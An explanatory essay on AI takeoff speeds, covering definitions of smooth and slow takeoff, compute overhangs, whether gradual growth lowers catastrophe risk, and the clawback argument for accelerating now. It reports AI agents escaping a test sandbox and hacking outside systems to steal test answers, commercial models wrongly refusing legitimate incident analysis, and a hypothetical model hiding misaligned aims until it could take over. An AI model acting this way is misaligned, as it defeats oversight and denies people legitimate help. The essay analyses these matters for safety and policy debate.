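# Whether a smoother AI takeoff is safer, and whether it matters what speeds progress up

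## What do "smooth", "slow" and "soon" mean, and what makes AI progress faster?

An AI takeoff is the period from when AI begins to transform the world to when it far exceeds human ability. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long argued over how gradual it will be. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected decades of piecemeal invention, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected a rush to superintelligence lasting between a few hours and a few years. Many people now think AI is less dangerous if its abilities grow gradually rather than suddenly, because engineers and governments can then learn from each system before a much stronger one arrives.

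Some people also conclude that faster progress today can be worth having, because it leaves less room for a jump later. The best-known statement of this view is from 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote that many people there thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case for this at length. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can.) Whether the argument holds depends largely on what "slow" means, and perhaps also on where the extra speed comes from.

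### Timelines, length and jumps

Timelines are how long it will be until AI reaches some advanced level, such as matching human experts at nearly all mental work. Someone who expects that in 2028 has short timelines, and someone who expects it in 2060 has long ones. We can't infer from either date how the takeoff will go.

A slow takeoff is one that takes a long time on the calendar. How long it must take to count as slow depends on when the takeoff is said to begin and end, and writers disagree about both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the beginning at roughly human-level AI. On his scale, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarises, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy,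 put the beginning much earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20% of mental work (weighted by its economic value), and the end at AI that could automate all of it. Davidson expects a takeoff measured this way to last roughly a few years, a length Bostrom would call moderate.

In a smooth, or continuous, takeoff, each AI system is only somewhat more capable than the last. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses Katja Grace's measure of a jump, which is the number of years it would have taken to make the same improvement at the old pace. If the record on a test has been rising by 14 points a year and a new model beats it by 42, that is a three-year jump. The size of the jump depends on which past trend one extrapolates. A forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated the previous century's growth would have badly underestimated growth in the next, even though industrialisation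 did not happen at a single moment.

A takeoff can be smooth and fast. Suppose a company releases a new model every week, and each can do two percentage points more of the world's mental work than the one before. If the first model can do 20%, the company reaches 100% after 40 weeks with no jump. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

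A takeoff can also be slow and jumpy. Suppose AI stays at 20% for ten years until one discovery lifts it to 60% within a month. It stays there for another ten years, until a second discovery lifts it to 100% within a month. The takeoff lasts two decades, but nearly all of the change happens in two months.

### Christiano's "slow"

Much of the confusion goes back to *Takeoff speeds*, an influential essay by Paul Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback. The essay proposed an economic test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

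World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows nearly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So a world that passes the test goes through several years of growth too fast to overlook before output doubles in a single year. Past growth mostly passes the test too. The research group AI Impacts checked historical estimates of world output and found only two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one around the beginning of agriculture. A takeoff that failed the test would be very unusual, though not without precedent.

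Christiano's reason for expecting a pass is that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to build than the thing itself. Before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, someone will have AI that is merely very powerful, and that should already change the economy a great deal. Hence the odd-sounding claim in the essay that under slow takeoff "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner". Fix the date at which superintelligence arrives, and compare the years just before it. In the fast story those years look fairly ordinary. In Christiano's slow story they are already wild. "Sooner" here counts back from superintelligence, not forward from today. (Christiano was not certain of this: Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.)

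In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat log, Yudkowsky argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. His example is chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but haven't built spaceships. He expects world output to stay on its old trend until AI abruptly ends it, without output first doubling over a four-year period.

Someone who agrees with Christiano about the technology might still doubt the test, because it measures output, which can lag far behind ability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at its usual 3%. After two years the AI part is about a tenth the size of the rest, and total output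 has risen by about 16%. After three years the two parts are about equal. In the fourth year total output grows roughly fivefold, so the world fails the test even though the AI part grew steadily, without a jump.

"Slow" in Christiano's sense is therefore closer to "smooth" than to "long", and it may even mean shorter, as the LessWrong writer Raemon argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. In a smooth takeoff, people use each generation of AI to help build the next, so progress compounds from early on, whereas in a sharp one AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", and they seem better, because a policymaker who hears that experts expect a "slow" takeoff will reasonably infer that there is plenty of time.

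### What makes progress faster

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running AI. It depends on how many chips a developer uses, how good those chips are and how long they run. The quickest way to get more compute is to buy or rent a larger share of the chips that already exist. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the cost of training the leading models rises 3.5-fold a year.

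Building more and better chips takes longer. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Multiplying the 3.5-fold yearly growth in spending by the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI has measured since 2020. Most of the growth in compute therefore comes from bigger budgets.

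Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. OpenAI trained its small model gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 years earlier, and the newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The shares of AI's overall progress that come from methods and from spending are hard to measure, and estimates vary enormously.

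Skilled people and good data are the remaining inputs. Researchers find the methods, but doubling their number usually produces less than twice as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress may be better training data: cleaner text, examples written by other AI models, and practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spend billions of dollars on such data and environments.

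Forecasters like to fold all this into one number. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a developer trains its next model with 4 times the compute, and its methods have meanwhile become 3 times as efficient, then effective compute has grown 12 times. The new model should be about as capable as one that the developer had trained the old way with 12 times as many chips. Davidson splits the compute term further:

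$$\text{effective compute} = \text{efficiency} \times \text{compute per dollar} \times \text{dollars}$$

The factor of 4 might come, say, from doubling the budget and waiting for chips that do twice as much per dollar.

Davidson estimates the length of a takeoff from how much effective compute must grow and how fast it grows. His best guess is that AI able to do all mental work needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of it, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grows a little more than threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. When his simulation lets partly capable AI help with the research, that falls to about five years, and the median over many runs with varied assumptions is about three. A tenth of the runs finish within ten months, and a tenth take more than twelve years. Capability rises continuously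 with effective compute throughout, so even the ten-month takeoffs are smooth.

One number has its costs. It treats a gain from money and a gain from ideas as the same thing, which is precisely what is in question when someone asks whether one kind of speed-up is safer than another. The efficiency multiplier may also change with scale, since some methods help large training runs more than small ones. And the inputs feed each other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) borrows an equation from the economics of growth to describe this:

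$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is the efficiency of the methods and *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments; β and λ are both positive. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth of efficiency is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. Further improvement gets harder as *A* rises, so researchers need more and more compute for experiments to keep up the same percentage growth. If β and λ are equal, they need twice as much each time efficiency doubles. Buying chips this year therefore partly funds next year's algorithms, and nobody can cleanly separate the progress that comes from spending from the progress that comes from ideas.

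### Overhangs

An overhang is the potential for a quick gain in capability from an available input that nobody has yet applied, such as chips, money or a known method. The argument for going faster now relies heavily on this idea, because capability jumps when someone suddenly uses up a large overhang.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which the world already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody writes the software. The owners of that hardware can switch their machines over to running it, so the first such system has a great many copies almost at once. If the software comes while the necessary hardware is still expensive, the first system stays rare for some time.

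An overhang of money exists when AI developers could raise much more than they currently spend. Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million, but investors would pay $10 billion after one startling demonstration. Spending could then rise a hundredfold, but the increase would take time if the chips and buildings didn't exist yet. An overhang of money is therefore used up less abruptly than an overhang of idle chips.

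Alexander illustrates how an unused method can cause a sudden jump with a company that makes brilliant products but has never had a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions, and to outsiders it looks as if the company has suddenly gained some vast new power. Christiano explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans in a similar way. He argues that evolution left easy improvements unused in chimpanzees because it wasn't selecting them for science or technology. He thinks AI companies constantly look for such improvements and will seldom leave a big one unused. Yudkowsky is unpersuaded because a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain gave humans a whole range of abilities at once, and he thinks AI designers might come across a similar change.

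In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman reports that researchers use "compute overhang" in several incompatible senses. He suggests that the best one is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. With good enough methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware, so anyone who counts undiscovered methods can find an enormous overhang at any point in history. It is more useful to limit the term to what people could apply now and treat future discoveries as a separate source of surprise.

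### Where AI stood in December 2026

By one measure, AI progress has become faster without becoming noticeably jumpier. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of ability into a single scale. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which think a problem through before answering. Since then the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, against 6 a year for models without that ability, and up to early November 2026 it stayed close to a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Training compute alone is growing as fast as *effective* compute, which also counts better methods, grew at the start of takeoff in Davidson's simplest calculation. World output is growing by far less than 19% a year. Budgets still have room to rise, and companies and governments can still decide how quickly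 to use it. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest by January 2028.

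## Does gradual growth in capability lower the risk of catastrophe?

If AI goes on improving about as steadily as it has over the past two years, people will live with many intermediate systems before anyone builds one that could overpower humanity. Most arguments for a smooth takeoff are about the use people can make of those systems. Engineers can study them and put them to work on safety, accidents can serve as warnings, and governments and the public can get used to the technology. Each benefit has a condition, though. Some need small steps and others need plenty of time on the calendar, and gradual growth brings dangers of its own. (Whether anyone can make the takeoff more gradual by hurrying now is a separate question.)

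In most of these arguments, the catastrophe is a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer correct the systems or switch them off.

### Studying failures while they are small

Engineers can usually fix a fault in a weak system easily, and the fix has a good chance of working on a slightly stronger one. One example is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, such as finding the answers to a test instead of working them out. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI calls this a common problem in training and testing. When a weak model does it, the developer loses some time and some clean data. The same behavior could do serious damage in a model that runs a company's computer systems, so it is better to find it in a weak model first. After a sudden jump in capability, the safety methods developers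 relied on a month earlier may no longer work.

Small steps are not safer merely because they are small. Suppose a developer reaches superintelligence in 40 releases, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is

$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\%$$

which is no better than a single leap with a 33% chance of disaster. Now suppose the developer learns enough from each release to make the next one 10% less risky than the last. The total falls to about 9%. All of the improvement comes from the learning, so a smooth takeoff in which nobody takes the time to study the systems may gain very little.

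The lessons from weak systems also have to apply to strong ones, and some failures may appear only once a system could succeed at a takeover. For example, training might give a model aims that its developers would reject, and the model might be able to recognise tests. While it is weak, good behaviour serves those aims, because the developers would retrain it if it misbehaved. That reason to behave well disappears once it could take over. If its chance of success rose by a few percentage points with each version, and it acted only when the chance passed 50%, observers would see no attempts until a serious one, even though its capability had grown smoothly.

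Ordinary testing cannot distinguish this model from a well-meaning one, because both pass. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind researcher on this problem: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

The objection does assume a lot of competence, since a model that stays hidden has to judge its own chances correctly, notice every test and never slip. If growth is smooth, some versions may well have the bad aims but conceal them poorly, and some of those will act too early. That depends on whether the aims develop before the skill to hide them, which nobody knows yet. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, accepts that a real superintelligence would try to avoid giving any warning, but expects weaker systems to give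 people "a few extra chances along the way". That seems about right. Engineers can learn a great deal from weak systems about clumsy failures, but much less about concealed ones.

### Using each generation to align the next

Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what its developers and users intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for a superintelligence, but people may not have to do it alone. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that building an AI assistant that can do alignment research should be much easier than solving alignment. On this argument, people can check the assistant's work, because judging research is easier than doing it. The assistant can be a specialist, and it can always be a generation behind the newest model, so its developers have already had time to test it. It helps align its successor, which helps align the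 next model, and so on.

This argument depends more on small gaps in capability between generations than on the time between them. The chain could still hold if a new generation arrived every month, as long as each model could follow what the next one was doing, but a large jump in capability would break it.

Some people think AI is already useful enough for alignment research to make slowing down worthwhile. Mowshowitz quotes one observer who used to think slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) would have changed nothing. That observer now thinks an extra six months might decide how things go, because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers so much faster. Alexander recalls that in 2023 some people wanted to save any pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment research, and he believes that time has come. If they are right,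 a month in the middle of a takeoff would do more for safety than a month before it. A commenter on *Short timelines* guessed that it would do ten times as much.

The difficulty is knowing whether to trust the helper. A helper with hidden aims could deliberately leave flaws in its successor. Even an honest helper may share the blind spots of the model it is checking, since the same company probably trained both in much the same way. Judging the work may also stop being easier for people than doing it. Another commenter on the same essay points out that once AI is smarter than people, people can test it only with questions whose answers they don't know. As partial remedies, a computer can check a formal proof, and researchers can plant a fault in a model to see whether the helper finds it, though a planted fault may not look much like a real one.

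Developers also have to use the helpers and safeguards they have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to see the models' full capabilities. It maintains that the guardrails around its public products would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

### Giving laws and people time to adapt

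Governments mostly regulate in response to past events. Officials need time to notice a problem, draft a rule, get it passed and find people to enforce it. Everyone else needs time to learn which uses of AI are worthwhile, which frauds to expect and which skills still pay. *Short timelines* compares this adaptation to coevolution and suggests thinking of it in terms of how many attempts humanity gets at deploying AI safely.

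Here the length of the takeoff matters more than its smoothness, because the institutions that are supposed to respond need time to do so before it is over. Even a perfectly smooth takeoff is too short if it lasts only ten months.

Tom Davidson's median estimate in 2023 was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of mental work to being able to do all of it. The European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024), and most of the Act's duties began later still. On Davidson's timeline, a legislature that began drafting at the 20% mark and worked at the EU's speed would probably finish after AI could do all mental work.

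American policy has not been much quicker. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that placed safety duties on developers of powerful models. On 2 June 2026, according to PPC Land, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. It took about 17 months to bring back a weaker version of the earlier policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but told reporters that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

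Davidson's three-year figure dates from a time when AI contributed little to AI research. Later estimates suggest that the last stretch could go faster. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. In July 2026 Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that many experts considered an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, plausible within two years. Wolfe was describing when such a period might start, not how long it would last, but a government that takes three years to react would be too late in either case.

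A smooth trend at least makes planning easier. Legislators who can see roughly where capability is heading can write rules today that take effect when a model reaches a certain level. The rules might still fit badly, because by then AI will have changed the companies, agencies and jobs they were written for. There may also be a level of capability that society cannot adapt to, however slowly it arrives.

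People can also adapt only to the systems they know about. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, progress that is smooth inside the lab can look like a jump to outsiders. For example, OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July.

### More developers and more pressure

When capability grows in small steps, no developer gets far ahead and rivals can soon match each advance, so more companies and governments end up with powerful AI. *Short timelines* concedes this but argues that short timelines limit the problem, because the leaders would still be a handful of Western companies that might manage to coordinate.

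By 2026 powerful models had already spread further than that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for developers, the company tried to analyse the attack using the leading commercial models. They refused to help because their safeguards wrongly flagged the request as attempted hacking. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a capable Chinese model without those restrictions. This was useful, but anyone can download GLM-5.2, so an attacker could have used it too. Alexander adds that it helped less than some admirers of open models suggested. It explained some technical details after the fact but did not identify the culprit.

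Small steps also make it harder to hold a model back. If a new model is only slightly better than what competitors already sell, a developer that waits loses customers and does not seem to protect anyone, since something almost as dangerous is already on the market. Every developer can reason this way about every release. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects new models every couple of weeks that "significantly increase the consequences of model misuse and misalignment", and worries that international competition will leave little margin for error.

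A project that had jumped far ahead could spend months on testing without losing its lead. But the outcome would then depend on one team's care and competence, and whoever controlled that team would have enormous power over everyone else.

A minority of people who study AI risk conclude that the safest combination is long timelines with a fast takeoff, the opposite of what Altman recommended. Long timelines would give researchers decades to work out a theory of alignment before anyone needed it. With a fast takeoff, few developers would have dangerous systems, they would have little time to race one another, and the economy and the armed forces would not yet depend on AI.

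The trouble with this view is that theorists would have to make progress without powerful systems to study, and their methods would then have to work almost at the first attempt. The commenter who valued time during takeoff so highly thought alignment research had been more or less stuck before the language models of 2022, which is not an encouraging record. The view makes most sense if experiments on weak systems teach almost nothing about strong ones. If they teach a fair amount, we should want long timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines* also ranks that combination best in the abstract, if only it were available.

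### Gradual danger and sharp thresholds

Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, other physicists examined fears that it might create something that would destroy the Earth. Both groups concluded that the risk was not real, and the projects went ahead. In each case the danger would begin at one clear moment, so it was obvious when the risk had to be assessed and who had to do it.

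A gradual takeoff has no single moment when people face a large jump in capability. Each release is slightly more capable than the last, which caused no catastrophe. Reasonable people could approve every release and still reach a level of capability that nobody would have accepted in one jump. People who warned about earlier models would look foolish, although the harmlessness of a weak model is little evidence that a strong one is safe. Businesses would come to rely on AI and would resist any halt.

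Two cases are not much evidence that a sharp threshold leads people to stop, especially since the answer was reassuring both times and nobody had to give anything up. But they do suggest that a threshold makes people check the risks before going ahead. Developers and governments could create thresholds deliberately by deciding in advance at what level of capability they will pause and check. If they don't, it may take an accident to make them do so.

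### The warnings of 2026

According to the warning argument, a visible accident can persuade people whom theory has not, and they will then act before a worse one happens. A smooth takeoff should help, because systems that can do limited harm come before systems that can do unlimited harm. It is still unclear whether anyone is able to act, and the second half of 2026 was an early test of this.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment cut off from the internet. According to the company's report, AI agents got past the controls, reached the internet and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were trying to do well on the test, and Fortune (2026) reports that they broke in to steal the answers. Hugging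 Face had detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The disclosure date comes from Wang (2026), *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a Stanford student newspaper article hostile to the campaign for a slowdown.

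On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026) reported that day, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that it had 1,134 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The count soon passed 1,200. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In an interview released the same day, Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

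The incident stayed in the news. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covered OpenAI's technical report on 26 August, and *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the company's "warning shot" description the next day. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote 91 pages on the attack, and Platformer describes the argument that followed over whether lawmakers should hurry to build ways of pacing AI. By 12 September, both Altman and Amodei were calling for slower development, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026).

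On 29 September Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general.) According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. They also promised to work to stop their systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways.

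### What the incident changed

The incident may not have caused everything that came after it, because several developments were already under way. Trump had signed the order on reviewing new models seven weeks before the disclosure. Anthropic had published research in June on AI that improves itself, and later gave that research, not the incident, as its reason for supporting the letter. Protesters had marched through San Francisco on 11 July under the slogan "Stop the AI Race".

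The incident is most firmly linked to OpenAI's own conduct. Altman said that the company paused training afterward, but not whether the pause covered every model, and he called the incident the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI's report ends with a plan for tighter network controls, closer monitoring of what its models write while they reason, and a central team for handling incidents. The Kill Switch Act is also clearly connected to the incident. In a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Lieu gives the incident as one reason for the bill, along with what he considers insufficient guardrails on two Anthropic models. But the bill appeared only two days after the disclosure and may well have been in preparation already, so the incident may have affected its timing and how it was promoted more than its contents.

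It is less clear whether the incident prompted the letter. The letter appeared a week after the disclosure, and Fortune wrote that the incident had "sparked widespread alarm" in the laboratories. But the letter doesn't mention the incident. The signatories say they worry that companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capability could grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The letter also doesn't say when its organisers began work. A week is a short time to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand signatures at rival companies, but it is possible.

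The pattern of signatures is weak evidence that the incident was not the main motive for signing. In a count from 28 July that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. One might have expected the incident to prompt the strongest response at the company where it happened. But Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI risk, and OpenAI's staff may have had reasons to be cautious at the time.

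Wang argues that activists from the effective altruism movement, which has long treated advanced AI as a threat to humanity, exploited the incident to push for a slowdown. The article traces jobs, donations and funding that connect the movement to the two non-profits that helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. These ties are good evidence of who organised the letter and may help explain the speed, but they don't show that the signatories were insincere or that the danger was invented. Campaigners usually have their proposals ready before a disaster makes people willing to listen.

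The Accord's promise about unintended hacking closely matches the incident, and Basu presents the agreement as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Anthropic, too, had reported that its agents had hacked into other firms' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes several other pressures, including local anger about data centres and the approaching midterm elections. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Without a matching figure from before July, the poll cannot show that the incident changed anyone's mind. At most, one can reasonably conclude that the incident made such an agreement more likely and probably shaped one of its terms.

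### Who was able to act

People responded most firmly when they could act alone. OpenAI could pause its own training, and two congressmen could introduce a bill. Slowing the whole field requires cooperation between rival companies, and eventually between the United States and China. The response to that larger problem was a request for tools and a set of voluntary promises. The obstacle, as the letter's signatories had described it, is that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Alexander thinks removing any one company would slow progress by less than 10%, and might speed it up if its researchers and chips went to the leader.

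None of the September promises limits how fast capability may grow. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would not "stifle" the technology, and OpenAI launched products that act more independently. Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Outside experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to write their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Even some supporters of pacing want only a mild slowdown. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter and wants a temporary slowdown to a rate that would still be much faster than today's.

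Earlier signs had prompted a much smaller response. OpenAI's report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in the company's systems in early July. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Such behavior was apparently treated as a technical oddity rather than a warning until there was a victim outside the company. If this is typical, developers can see plenty of evidence during a smooth takeoff and still not act on it.

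People also disagreed about what the warning meant. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from how little harm resulted, and compares him to a patient with early cancer who is reassured that the first symptom is only a mild cough. The comparison is partly fair, because the small amount of damage shows only what these models did in one test, and stronger ones are on the way. But mild harm is also what advocates of gradual growth hoped for. The agents could break into a company but could not stop anyone from shutting them down, so their developer could investigate and change its methods.

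The Accord came ten weeks after the disclosure. That is quick for a government, but the Accord is a single page that nobody can enforce. At the pace of the past two years, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by almost three points in ten weeks.

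## Can faster progress now make the takeoff slower later?

A longer and smoother takeoff may be safer, and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders believed that moving quickly would help bring one about.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, Sam Altman explained the preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff. He wrote that short timelines seem "more amenable to coordination" and that they make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

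Altman wanted to go fast early and slow down later. In the same post, he expected that developers would have to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments, and he suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit the growth of compute for new models. Bostrom (2026) similarly recommends moving quickly to AGI, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, under the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He reaches this view by weighing the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes if they wait too long for the benefits AI might bring.

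Bostrom's plan requires someone to decide to pause. Altman hoped that some of the slowdown would happen on its own, because rapid early progress would have used up the spare compute. It is much harder to assess that hope than the value of a pause.

### The argument in steps

The most careful reconstruction of Altman's reasoning is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, by Rose Hadshar and a co-author. It has four steps:

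1. A slow, smooth takeoff is safer than a fast, jumpy one.
2. A slow, smooth takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.
3. Time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, so it can make sense to give up some time now to have more of it then.
4. People can get through such a takeoff without a catastrophe.

Neither writer worked at OpenAI or was in touch with its leaders. They wanted to write a version of the argument that Altman would recognise as his own. They found it stronger than they had expected, but say neither of them "fully buys" the conclusion. They were least sure of the fourth step, which mostly depends on how hard alignment is.

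The second step relies on the state of the industry in 2023. There were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western, and most acknowledged that AI was risky. Training a leading model took so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Over time, more companies would catch up, employees would leave to found rivals, and China would probably join the leaders. The compute overhang also seemed small compared with what it might become. A new chip technology or a surge of investment could suddenly increase the supply of compute, and a ban on large training runs would let unused chips accumulate.

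The argument depends heavily on the third step, because almost everyone would prefer both long timelines and a slow takeoff if they could have them. The case for hurrying works only if people who lose time now get some of it back later, when it is more useful. If that exchange is worthwhile, a leading laboratory might do well to use up whatever overhang exists, even though AGI would then arrive earlier. The same reasoning favours releasing systems over holding them back, because somebody else will probably release something similar a little later, and the public would then see a bigger jump.

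A commenter on the essay objects that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. In the commenter's view, companies have some influence over when AGI arrives and much less over what happens afterwards, so they are really choosing acceleration. The commenter then imagines two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, and acceleration cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the other, overhangs largely determine how fast AI improves, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%.

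On these numbers, acceleration is clearly the better choice, and it would still be better if the second world had a probability of only 3%. But the result depends almost entirely on the rise from 5% to 50%, which the commenter made up. A better answer would require knowing roughly how much time a speed-up now would add to the takeoff later.

### What a day of speed-up gives back

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day through earlier improvements to language model agents would slow it down by half a day later. These agents use a language model to work through a long task in many steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, Christiano reasoned, the neglected improvements would be "dry tinder", and somebody would make them all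 in a rush once the money came. Making some of them earlier would leave fewer for the rush.

Suppose, for example, that better agents bring next year's level of capability a day closer but bring dangerous AI only half a day closer. People then have a day less before AI reaches next year's level and half a day more between that level and the dangerous one, so they lose half a day overall.

Whether they are better off depends on how much more useful the later time is. Let *r* be the number of days that come back for each day of speed-up, which is the clawback, and let *v* be the value of a later day compared with a day now. Then

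$$\text{net gain} = rv - 1$$

measured in days of present time. Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5 and *v* was 2, so the gain and the loss cancel. Other values give very different answers:

| Days returned per day of speed-up (*r*) | Net gain if a later day is worth 2 days now | Net gain if it is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −3 |

A speed-up is worthwhile only if *r* is greater than 1/*v*. If no time is regained later, the value of later time makes no difference. If *r* is negative, meaning that the speed-up also hastens later progress, a high value for later time makes the speed-up worse. So the claim that time near the end matters most is an argument for speeding up now only if we already have reason to expect clawback.

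Christiano's range for *r* in the case of agents ran from 0 to 0.9, which includes everything from a total loss to a clear gain. A commenter on *Short timelines* used a different argument to reach an exchange rate of about one half. If better algorithms and better hardware contribute about equally, and hardware keeps improving while research stops, then a six-month pause loses about three months later. The two guesses agree, which is some reassurance, but neither is a measurement.

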